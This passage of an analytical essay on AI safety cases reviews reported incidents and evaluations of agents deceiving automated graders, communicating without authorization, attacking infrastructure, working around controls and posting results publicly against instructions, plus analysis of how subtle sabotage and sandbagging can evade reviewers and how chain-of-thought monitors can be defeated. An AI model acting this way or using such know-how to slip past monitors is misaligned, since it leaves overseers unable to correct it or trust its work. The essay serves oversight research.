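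They mostly tried to conceal cheating from automated graders. OpenAI says it found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", but it did not answer when reporters asked whether this meant there had been some. It also says the tampering did not affect the records the graders reviewed.

A grader checks answers and a monitor looks for agents working together, but both judge an agent's work, so an agent willing to deceive one may be willing to deceive the other. The incident is therefore fairly good evidence that these models were inclined to hide misconduct, but weak evidence that they were skilled at hiding cooperation.

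The agents' readable messages are also weak evidence that they lacked the skill to hide their coordination. They had no reasoning monitor to evade, so the messages don't show what they would have written if one had been watching. The incident therefore doesn't give a control argument an upper limit on how well the agents could hide.

The outside investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review the incident, even though some instances of that model had taken part in it. An internal research model was responsible for most of the incident. According to Axios, the investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They wrote in their report, as quoted by Mother Jones, that reading everything by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in that time.

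The investigators noticed no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected it. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, had no strong reason to think that the model would sabotage the work, though he expected this to change with future models. His judgement is reasonable, but it amounts to saying that the model was probably honest, which in a safety case is a trustworthiness argument. The investigators relied on this argument because they had no time for anything else.

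### What isolation can still contribute

OpenAI had isolated these agents by not enabling communication between them, but this restriction failed. Clearing the first message board delayed them by only a few days. A safety case for models at this level needs evidence that the isolation holds against agents trying to get around it.

One objection is that OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software used in the ChatGPT product could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. This is a good reason not to expect similar attacks from ordinary customers' agents, but it matters less for a control argument, which already assumes that the models will attempt them.

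Neither the incident nor the experiments of Aharon and colleagues measured how well the agents could hide their coordination. A direct test would give several copies a reason to cooperate, tell a monitor to look for cooperation, and record how often the monitor recognized it. The copies would have to know about the monitor, or the test would have the same main weakness as the evidence from July. A developer would also need to repeat the test for each new model, because a failure to hide would only show a limit in skill that a later model might not have.

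Training has already made unauthorized communication more common in at least one case. OpenAI found that the more severe forms, such as sharing data with other agents, increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The company believes the behavior started because its models generalized from training in which they were supposed to work in teams. Customers want agents that can divide up a large job, so developers have a commercial reason to continue that kind of training. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which may make them less likely to join a group like the one in July. But two copies could still make the same choice because they have the same weights.

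## How good are models at sabotage that looks like an honest mistake?

One copy of the coding agent can do serious damage alone if the reviewer approves its harmful change, or if whoever later finds the damage mistakes it for a bug. In tests developers published in late 2025 and early 2026, models were mostly bad at this kind of sabotage, even when the testers told them to try. But there were few tests, and the developers have since replaced the models they covered.

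### What a convincing mistake requires

Suppose the coding agent is trying to weaken the company's login system. It must be able to build a working login system, because the reviewer will reject a change that breaks the surrounding code. It must also know what the reviewing model and the engineers check. And it must judge well which errors look ordinary, since a mistake that no competent programmer would make attracts attention even if it passes every formal check.

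Training a model to write code mainly teaches it to build things that work, because passing or failing tests gives it a clear signal to learn from. The tests don't teach it who will review its code at a particular company or what those reviewers tend to overlook, though an agent with persistent memory could learn some of this from notes on past reviews. The model also has to judge which errors would look ordinary to a reviewer, and it may be bad at this kind of deception even if it programs very well.

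Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) provides some evidence that cybersecurity skill and stealth can develop separately. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It scored about the same as the older models on tests of stealth, except on one challenge, where it did much worse.

### Google DeepMind's stealth tests

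Phuong and colleagues designed the stealth tests as part of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case on scheming. They argued that to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, a model would need both to be as stealthy as the most capable people and to have basic *situational awareness*, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. The safety case therefore holds as long as the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

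In each stealth challenge, the model has to reach a devious goal without raising suspicion. In one, it answers customer-support tickets under rules that slow it down, while a separate system occasionally checks whether it is following them. To score highly, the model has to understand the checks as well as do the job well. The eleven situational awareness challenges test whether a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular environment. In one, the task needs a longer output than the agent's settings allow, so the agent has to notice the limit and change it.

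Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. (Google DeepMind mentions a fifth stealth challenge in one passage but reports a score out of four.) Google DeepMind took these results as evidence that the model could not yet significantly undermine human control. But with only four stealth challenges, one more success would have doubled the stealth score.

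The finding mattered because outside testers found that the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was still very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The company needed this argument from inability because tests of the model's conduct had found problems.

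Outside testers also examined whether the model could sabotage AI research. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. Google DeepMind's own stealth tests showed almost no increase in ability. The two sets of tests measured different tasks, and neither is obviously the better guide to what a model could do inside a company.

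Three months later, one of the two missing abilities had begun to appear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Its results on the other challenges were uneven, and it stayed below the company's alert threshold, which is meant to warn before a model becomes dangerous. Its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. Over the same period, the average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where a human-written solution scores 1.

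The February results support the view that technical work and stealth are separate skills. They also show that a score can go from failing to nearly perfect in a single release. If situational awareness keeps improving, the safety case will rest only on models' weakness at stealth.

### The case that Claude Opus 4.6 would be caught

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, asks whether the model, acting on its own inside an organization that relies on it, could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, and in six of them the sabotage would have to pass as ordinary work:

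- doing safety research slightly worse than the model is able to, across many projects
- sabotaging one particular safety project
- planting flaws in code that would help a later, misaligned model
- corrupting the data used to train later models
- sabotaging research at another AI developer
- distorting decisions inside a major government

In the remaining two, the model either copies itself out of the company and operates independently, or keeps an unauthorized copy of itself running inside the company. Neither would look like an honest mistake to anyone who discovered it.

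Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible". It argued that models trained the way Opus 4.6 was are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. It said its tests had found no sign of such goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It also argued that the model's limited ability to carry out long plans, or to reason without showing its reasoning, would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards.

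This argument relies on the model being bad at deception, which makes harmful acts easier to stop and evidence of good character more believable. We learn little from a clean test result if the model could have faked it. If the model became much better at hiding sabotage, Anthropic would have less reason to trust either its safeguards or the model itself.

The main measurement comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is told to complete a suspicious task without attracting attention while it works on an ordinary one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in text that a monitor read, and 16% when it could not reason in text. The 18% rate was higher than that of recent models. In results from the model's system card, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as significantly stronger than earlier models at this kind of task and called the finding concerning.

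Anthropic also pointed to Opus 4.6's carelessness. In internal testing, the model sometimes miscalculated dates, ignored available tools and accidentally deleted files. Anthropic argued that a model that makes such mistakes would probably also slip up while hiding a goal across many tests and monitored sessions.

Anthropic acknowledged that its measurements could prove little. SHADE-Arena had no human baseline and no clear threshold for concern. The testers had improved their prompts but had not fine-tuned the model to bring out its full ability at sabotage, a step that Clymer and colleagues require. A second test measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. The model did so poorly that Anthropic had no confidence in the result.

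METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. METR also reviewed a revised version dated 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match it in substance.

### What an 18% success rate means

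Anthropic inferred from the SHADE-Arena score that a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That depends on how many times the model has to succeed. If every failed attempt led to discovery, the chance of escaping notice would be 18% for one attempt, about 3% for two and 0.6% for three. A model that kept attempting sabotage would soon be caught, but one that waited for a single important opportunity would have an 18% chance of success, which is far too high if the result could be a catastrophe.

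A failed attempt may also go unnoticed, because the model can fail by not finishing the harmful task. If half of all failures went unnoticed (an invented figure), the model would have a 59% chance of escaping notice on each attempt and about a 21% chance of escaping notice on three attempts in a row. To use a score like this in a safety case, a developer has to report how often the monitor recognized an attempt separately from how often the model didn't finish the harmful task.

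The estimate also assumes that the agent's work resembles the test. Anthropic's testers gave the model its harmful task, whereas a real saboteur would choose its own. It could skip any task that looked too difficult, which would raise its success rate. But it would also have to find an opportunity on its own, which might be harder than the test.

### Later models and borrowed results

Anthropic's claims about this weakness have narrowed. One of the three main claims in its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) was that the model was weak at deception on complex tasks, though Anthropic warned that it was not highly confident its tests had brought out the model's ability. By February 2026, the claim was that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's own assessment. The narrower claim is easier to defend as models get better at deception, but customers learn less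 from it about what the model could get past their own reviewers.

In a later risk report, Anthropic extended its assessment to variants of its models, including a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. A variant like this is probably about as skilled at sabotage as the original, so the original's results on tests of skill may also apply to it. Evidence about the original's conduct applies less readily, because the developer changed how the variant behaves.

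By the summer of 2026, both companies were relying partly on results from earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Relying on the earlier assessment is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any error in it now affects two models.

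Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), also from July, gives no new stealth scores. The company judged that the model had no meaningful new capabilities in the areas its safety framework covers, so it relied on the February results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 12%. Relying on the older stealth results is reasonable if models can get much better at coding without getting better at stealth. The earlier Gemini scores suggest that they can, but two releases are weak evidence. If stealth does improve with coding skill, companies whose agents write code are most at risk.

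Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, a much stronger model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers AI control as one of the company's safeguards. According to the commentator thezvi's summary of the findings in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model is much more aware of being evaluated and, when it has a motive, can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. The February stealth scores should not reassure anyone about this model.

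Google DeepMind has also changed how it classifies stealth and situational awareness. In November 2025 it treated them as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. A later version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* gives them a "tracked capability level", separate from the critical levels for AI research.

### Telling sabotage from error

Even a reviewer who finds a deliberate flaw may not realize that it was deliberate. Suppose 2% of the coding agent's 5,000 daily changes contain an honest bug, or 100 a day. If the agent also plants one flaw a week, only one of that week's 701 bugs is deliberate. Engineers who find it will probably fix it without investigating the agent. The fix prevents the harm, but the agent will still be running and can try again.

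A closer look at the flaw helps only if sabotage looks different from error. Statisticians express the difference as a *likelihood ratio*, which here is the chance of seeing such a flaw if the agent is sabotaging the code, divided by the chance of seeing it if the agent made an honest mistake. The rule for updating is:

odds of sabotage after inspection = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before inspection, the odds that the flaw is sabotage are 1 to 700. If such a flaw is ten times as common in sabotage as in honest error, inspection raises the odds to 1 to 70, so the chance of sabotage is still below 2%. The better the agent is at judging which errors look ordinary, the closer that factor of ten falls to 1. If it reaches 1, even an expert reviewer can't learn anything about the agent's intentions by inspecting the flaw.

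The company could instead watch for an increase in the number of bugs. If bugs occur independently, the daily total will vary by about ten through chance, so five deliberate flaws a day would not stand out on any one day. Over 16 days, the average would be high enough to look suspicious, but only if the company knew how many accidental bugs to expect. To measure that, the company would need an equally skilled agent that it knew to be honest, and with such an agent it would not need the control protocol. The expected number would also change with each new version of the agent.

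As Anthropic says, an agent that makes many honest mistakes is less likely to keep a secret for long. But those mistakes also make any flaws it introduces deliberately harder to spot.

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it tested its own auditing methods. In one test, researchers instructed each of ten versions of an older Claude model to behave oddly in some way, and an automated auditor identified the odd behavior in seven. One of the three behaviors it missed was holding back on research work, which Anthropic notes "could be confused with ordinary capability weakness". Holding back is also the first of the eight dangers in Anthropic's risk assessment.

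The auditors did better when the sabotage was obvious. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. In another exercise, a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four models that researchers had trained to be subtly misaligned. It also found some concerning behavior in all four comparison models. Anthropic attributes that behavior to how it had trained them. All these exercises used weaker models than Opus 4.6.

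Measuring the skill directly is also hard because the tester has to know whether the model committed sabotage. In SHADE-Arena, the testers assign the harmful task themselves, so they can check whether the model completed it. A company using the agent doesn't know whether it has attempted any sabotage. If sabotage succeeds, the company sees what looks like sound work or an ordinary bug, so a year without known incidents could mean that the agent is honest or that it is very good at sabotage.

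Engineers can run code to see what it does, but if an agent reports that a promising safety technique failed in an experiment, the only real check may be to repeat the experiment. When an agent advises a government, well-informed people may disagree about the right decision, so there may be no identifiable error. Tests on tasks with a clear answer may therefore overstate how well reviewers would catch sabotage in research or advice. A model could also underperform on purpose in the test.

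### Do monitors improve along with the models?

Developers can also use better models as monitors. If the reviewing model improves as quickly as the coding agent, the company need not become less safe. The reviewer also has some lasting advantages. It can examine the same change several times, run extra tests, and needs to notice only one detail that the agent got wrong.

Greater reliability should also help the reviewer. If the agent's honest bugs fell from 100 a day to one, a single deliberate flaw each week would be one of only eight bugs that week, and the company could investigate every bug as a possible attack. This is the best reason to think that progress might make subtle sabotage harder, at least in code. The benefit would be smaller in research, where results are often disappointing even when nobody has made a mistake.

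A reviewer that is both skilled enough and trustworthy is hard to find. The newest model may be the most skilled, but it is not independent when it reviews copies of itself. An older model that the company has more reason to trust will fall further behind the agent with each release, unless the company finds ways to improve it. So general progress in AI does not by itself keep monitors ahead of agents, and a developer who relies on this reply has to test the specific agent and reviewer it uses together. The 18% for Opus 4.6 came from one such pairing and would change if Anthropic replaced either the agent or the reviewer.

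Even a better reviewer cannot tell whether an agent introduced a flaw on purpose if the flaw looks exactly like an honest mistake. Such a reviewer would still need time and computing power to repeat a month-long experiment.

Anthropic acknowledges that monitors covered a model's reasoning and actions in its tests but do not always do so in real deployments. It believed that they covered enough different settings to catch Opus 4.6 if the model were hiding a dangerous goal, provided the model was not dramatically better at deception than the tests had indicated.

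## How long can a model pursue a plan?

Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model being bad at carrying out long plans, which could mean several things. Suppose the coding agent wanted the company's login system to be open to attack by the end of the year. It would have to complete long stretches of technical work without losing track of the task. It would have to plan the steps and revise them when engineers rewrote part of the system. It would also need a goal months away, or it would have no reason to begin.

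Completing long tasks, planning them, and having goals that extend beyond them do not always go together. An agent might finish a week of work that a person has planned for it and still be unable to plan that work itself. An agent that plans well might have no goals beyond the end of its current task. Most of the evidence is about completing long tasks, because researchers can set a task and check whether the model finished it. There is much less evidence about planning and hardly any direct evidence about goals.

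### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, one of the organizations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about 110 minutes for o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

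METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that earned their score by cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

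Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p(t) is 80%.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long the agent works alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If, hypothetically, the coding agent worked four times as fast as an engineer, it could finish a 16-hour task in four hours, so a company that ended every session after four hours would still leave it enough time.

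Many small jobs don't add up to a long task either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A plan to weaken the login system over several months would be this kind of task.

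### The latest values

METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about four hours for the same model.

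The interval is wide because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem. It was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR's next set of results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits The Information with the finding that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The working-week figure is second-hand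 and has no interval or 80% value, so a safety case could not rest much on it, though it roughly agrees with an estimate of 30 to 40 hours that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, made from Anthropic's own index of model ability.

These values depend on which tasks METR uses and whom it times. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, though neither model had changed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as individual testers differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so the true value for a model estimated at 16 hours could be as low as 7 or as high as 37. The doubling time changed by less than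 10% in every version of the analysis. We therefore know the pace of change better than we know how long a task a given model can complete.

### Reliability and the 80% horizon

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails half of its 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it fails only one task in five. Comparing the two horizons gives some evidence about how the agent fails.

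Suppose first that failure is equally likely at every moment, like a puncture on a long drive. The chance of finishing would then be p(t) = 0.5^(t/h), halving each time the task grew by another h. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, on METR's original tasks. A steady failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured value was 27.

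Opus 4.5 was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than its headline figure of 289 minutes suggested. If its failure rate had stayed constant throughout a task, it would have failed about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but on METR's curve it failed 20%. It also did better on long tasks than its record on short ones would predict. At the failure rate implied by the 27-minute tasks, it would have completed only about 9% of the 289-minute tasks, but it completed half.

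The likely reason is that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Some tasks contained something it could not do, and it might have met that obstacle in the first ten minutes. Most of its failures were not random slips that build up over the hours.

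The horizon is therefore a poor upper limit on the length of task a model can complete. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, and the resulting curve gives it a 21% chance of completing a 48-hour task, ten times its horizon. A constant failure rate would give it 0.1%. METR had very few tasks anywhere near that length, so the 21% is not a reliable estimate, but a safety case based on a five-hour limit would have been badly wrong.

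As with subtle sabotage, how much an agent's low reliability protects a company depends on whether anyone notices its failures. If failures go unnoticed, even a 10% chance of success matters. If any slip would expose the agent, the right measure is the 80% horizon or something stricter. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

Both figures for Opus 4.5 predate METR's March 2026 correction to its calculations. The gap may also be narrowing. For Mythos Preview, four hours is a quarter of 16, not far from the third expected under steady failure. The true fraction could be smaller, because 16 hours is a minimum.

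### Clean tasks and messy work

METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can attempt them fairly and a computer can score them. The human completion times it reports are therefore closer to a new hire's than to those of an engineer who knows the code. Naam cites estimates that the difference can be as much as tenfold, in which case a 16-hour task might take an experienced insider less than two hours.

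Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, sets out other differences that METR acknowledges. None of the tasks involve other agents, few require economy with a scarce resource, and very few punish a mistake. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace workers or cause a catastrophe. That seems too strong for a coding agent, whose daily work is much like METR's software tasks. But a covert plan would include several of the missing difficulties, since the agent would be working among reviewers and a single error could give it away. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when they are scored on the work as a whole and not only on passing automatic checks.

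The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

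Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth finding out, which is closer to forming a plan than to completing one. These results offer some reassurance that models plan worse than they code. The reassurance is limited because a saboteur already knows its goal, needs only a workable way to reach it, and can often check whether a step worked.

### A model that kept trying

METR's tasks do not measure what a model does when it is blocked and the sensible response is to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. This model often kept trying where earlier models had stopped.

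In one internal test on a public benchmark, a model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour getting past a restriction and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had abandoned that part of the task. This doesn't suggest a secret ambition, since the model was finishing the job as it understood it.

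Even so, a restriction gives less protection against a more persistent model. If each attempt to get past it has a 3% chance of success, a model that makes 40 independent attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who had tested the restriction only on models that gave up after one attempt would have learned very little about how well it holds against models that keep trying.

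OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior before the model went into limited internal use. The company says that evaluations designed for models with shorter horizons may miss such actions. For example, a test that ends after 20 minutes cannot record what a model does after an hour. OpenAI now wants its evaluations to resemble real use in the length of the runs as well as the kind of work, and it has built new ones from the failures it observed. These will be better at catching the same failures again than at revealing new ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can cover everything.

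### Why approving single actions became insufficient

Many controls for AI assistants check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and refer sensitive ones to the user. This works well when an agent takes a few actions and then returns the result, because almost any of those actions shows the agent's purpose.

Suppose the coding agent works for three days. On the first day, it copies some customer records into a test folder because a test needs realistic data. On the third day, it lets an outside contractor read the folder because the contractor is helping with the tests. A reviewer could reasonably approve either step alone, but together they expose customer records to an outsider. A reviewer who sees only the second step has no reason to ask what is in the folder.

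OpenAI found that a long-running model can also learn from being blocked. In one case, after a control blocked the model, it worked out what the control did not cover and continued towards its goal using steps the control allowed. It said it was doing this, to the user and in its chain of thought. Anyone reading the whole session would have noticed, but a check limited to individual actions did not take these statements into account.

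The monitor that OpenAI then built reviews the whole *trajectory*, meaning the sequence of actions in a session so far, and assesses what outcome those actions are working towards. This is harder than checking whether an action breaks a rule. The monitor has to follow days of work and infer its purpose before the damage is done, so it needs something like a long horizon of its own, though following a plan is usually easier than devising one. It also raises false alarms, and each time it pauses a session the user has to decide whether to continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less.

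OpenAI said it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but that record covers only monitored sessions. On the day it published the statement, it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which its monitors had not covered.

### How often agents finish real research

A model that keeps trying may still fail most of the time. OpenAI's November 2026 update *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's internal research tasks on their own.

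| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still failed about two-thirds of the longer tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the improvement may not be real. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

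The table allows a rough check of the earlier calculation. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, so a steady failure rate would square the chance of success. For October, this would reduce the first group's 46% to 21% in the second group, but the actual figure was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. In real research, as on METR's original tasks, extra length reduced success by less than a steady failure rate would.

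Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks badly mislead people about real work. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. For Google he puts the figure at about nine minutes. Both are far below the four hours he reads from METR's chart, so a manager who expected four hours of dependable work from an agent would be disappointed. A safety case needs to know how long a task can be before the agent is very unlikely to complete it. If the coding agent had a 35% chance of completing a harmful plan that would take an engineer most of a day, it could not be called incapable of carrying out that plan.

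People still do most of the planning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says that in OpenAI's data up to August, agents rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once, as Fortune (2026) also reported. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents were still weak at planning experiments and at research judgement in the November update.

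These figures partly reflect what researchers choose to delegate, so they may understate what agents could plan if asked. There are also early signs that agents are contributing more ideas. Infobae reports that researchers working on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

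### Do short training episodes produce short-term aims?

Even a model that could form and complete a months-long plan would need a reason to pursue one. Developers now do much of their training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Each attempt is an *episode*. What happens after an episode ends doesn't affect its reward, so the training doesn't directly reward the model for sacrificing anything during the episode for a benefit that arrives after it ends.

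Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a hopeful conclusion from this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. He said developers were training models over episodes that lasted a week at most, not a year. He therefore expected models to learn to grab short-term reward, and thought they were less likely to develop the ambitious, distant goals that would make it worthwhile to gather power first.

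If Shah is right, overseers have a large advantage, because they will see small failures early. A model that cares only about its current task has no reason to behave perfectly for months while it waits for an important opportunity. It will cheat whenever it benefits from cheating.

An obvious objection is that training episodes are getting longer. Shah limited his claim with "for now", and customers want agents that can handle bigger jobs. Seven weeks after the interview, OpenAI wrote of models whose actions may unfold over hours, days "or even weeks". OpenAI was describing how the models are used, not how long their training episodes are, so this is only a hint. But a developer that sells agents for week-long tasks has an obvious reason to train them on such tasks.

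An agent can also do more in a week than a person can. If it worked day and night at an engineer's pace, it would get through more than four 40-hour working weeks. At four times that pace it would get through about 17, which is long enough to reward a fair amount of patience. A model can also carry habits beyond the situations in which it learned them. OpenAI believes its agents did this when training for teamwork led them to communicate without permission. Short episodes therefore make distant goals less likely but don't rule them out. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could also take up a goal recorded in an earlier session.

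Shah's argument is about models' aims, so in a safety case it supports the claim that a model is trustworthy. It can't support a control argument, which already assumes the worst about the model's aims. Models with short-term aims can also do harm. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to do well on a test.

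## How much rests on models reasoning in readable text?

An overseer who can read an agent's reasoning doesn't have to guess its aims from its actions alone. For example, the long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 wrote in its chain of thought that it was working around a control. This kind of help depends partly on the model's behavior, since a model can leave things out of what it writes. It also depends on a limit in the design of most models, which cannot reason for long without writing.

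### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Most language models are *transformers*, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token passes through the layers in order, each layer performs its own mathematical operations on the output of the layer below, and text comes out at the top (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*). A reasoning model writes its intermediate steps as text, which goes back in at the bottom of the stack to produce the next steps.

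Suppose the stack has L layers. A layer does a great deal of work in parallel, but any step that needs the result of an earlier step has to wait for a higher layer. The model can therefore perform only about L steps in sequence before it has to write something. If it writes T tokens, it goes through the stack T times:

- without written reasoning: about L steps in sequence
- with T tokens of written reasoning: up to about L × T steps in sequence

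A model with 100 layers (an invented figure) that wrote 2,000 tokens could perform up to 200,000 steps in sequence instead of 100.

While processing a new token, the model can also use intermediate results from earlier tokens. This doesn't get around the limit, because each layer can use only results from the layers below it. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token the model writes.

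The limit applies to the number of steps, not to how hard a problem looks to people. A model that has learned a shortcut may need only a few steps to solve a problem that takes a person many. The limit forces long reasoning to pass through text, but whether a reader can understand that text depends on how the developer trained the model.

### What the monitor gains

Long plans depend most on written reasoning. If the coding agent were trying to weaken the login system over several months, it would have to revise its plan whenever engineers rewrote part of the code. Each revision would take many steps that build on one another, so some of those steps would probably appear in its chain of thought.

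Written reasoning is most valuable to the monitor when the harm is subtle sabotage, because the flaw alone may not show whether it was deliberate. In the earlier example, the odds that a given bug was deliberate were 1 to 700. Suppose the monitor finds a harmful purpose in the agent's reasoning for half of all deliberate flaws, and wrongly finds one for 1 in 1,000 honest bugs. Such a finding has a likelihood ratio of 500, which raises the chance of sabotage to about 42%. If the agent wrote so little that its purpose showed in only 5% of deliberate flaws, the same finding would raise the chance to only about 7%, and the monitor would find no sign of a harmful purpose in the other 95%.

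An agent's reasoning when it writes or uses a note can also reveal the note's purpose, which is often unclear from the note itself.

Readable reasoning protects least against covert coordination between copies of a model. Copies that send each other messages have to write them, and may also reason about how to act on them. But copies can also make matching choices without reasoning about each other, and then a monitor might find no mention of other copies in either one's reasoning.

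### How much models can do without writing

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well models solve competition mathematics problems in a single pass through the model's layers, with no written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of 3.6 minutes. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, reached 30.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. AISI warned that the estimate for Astra might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

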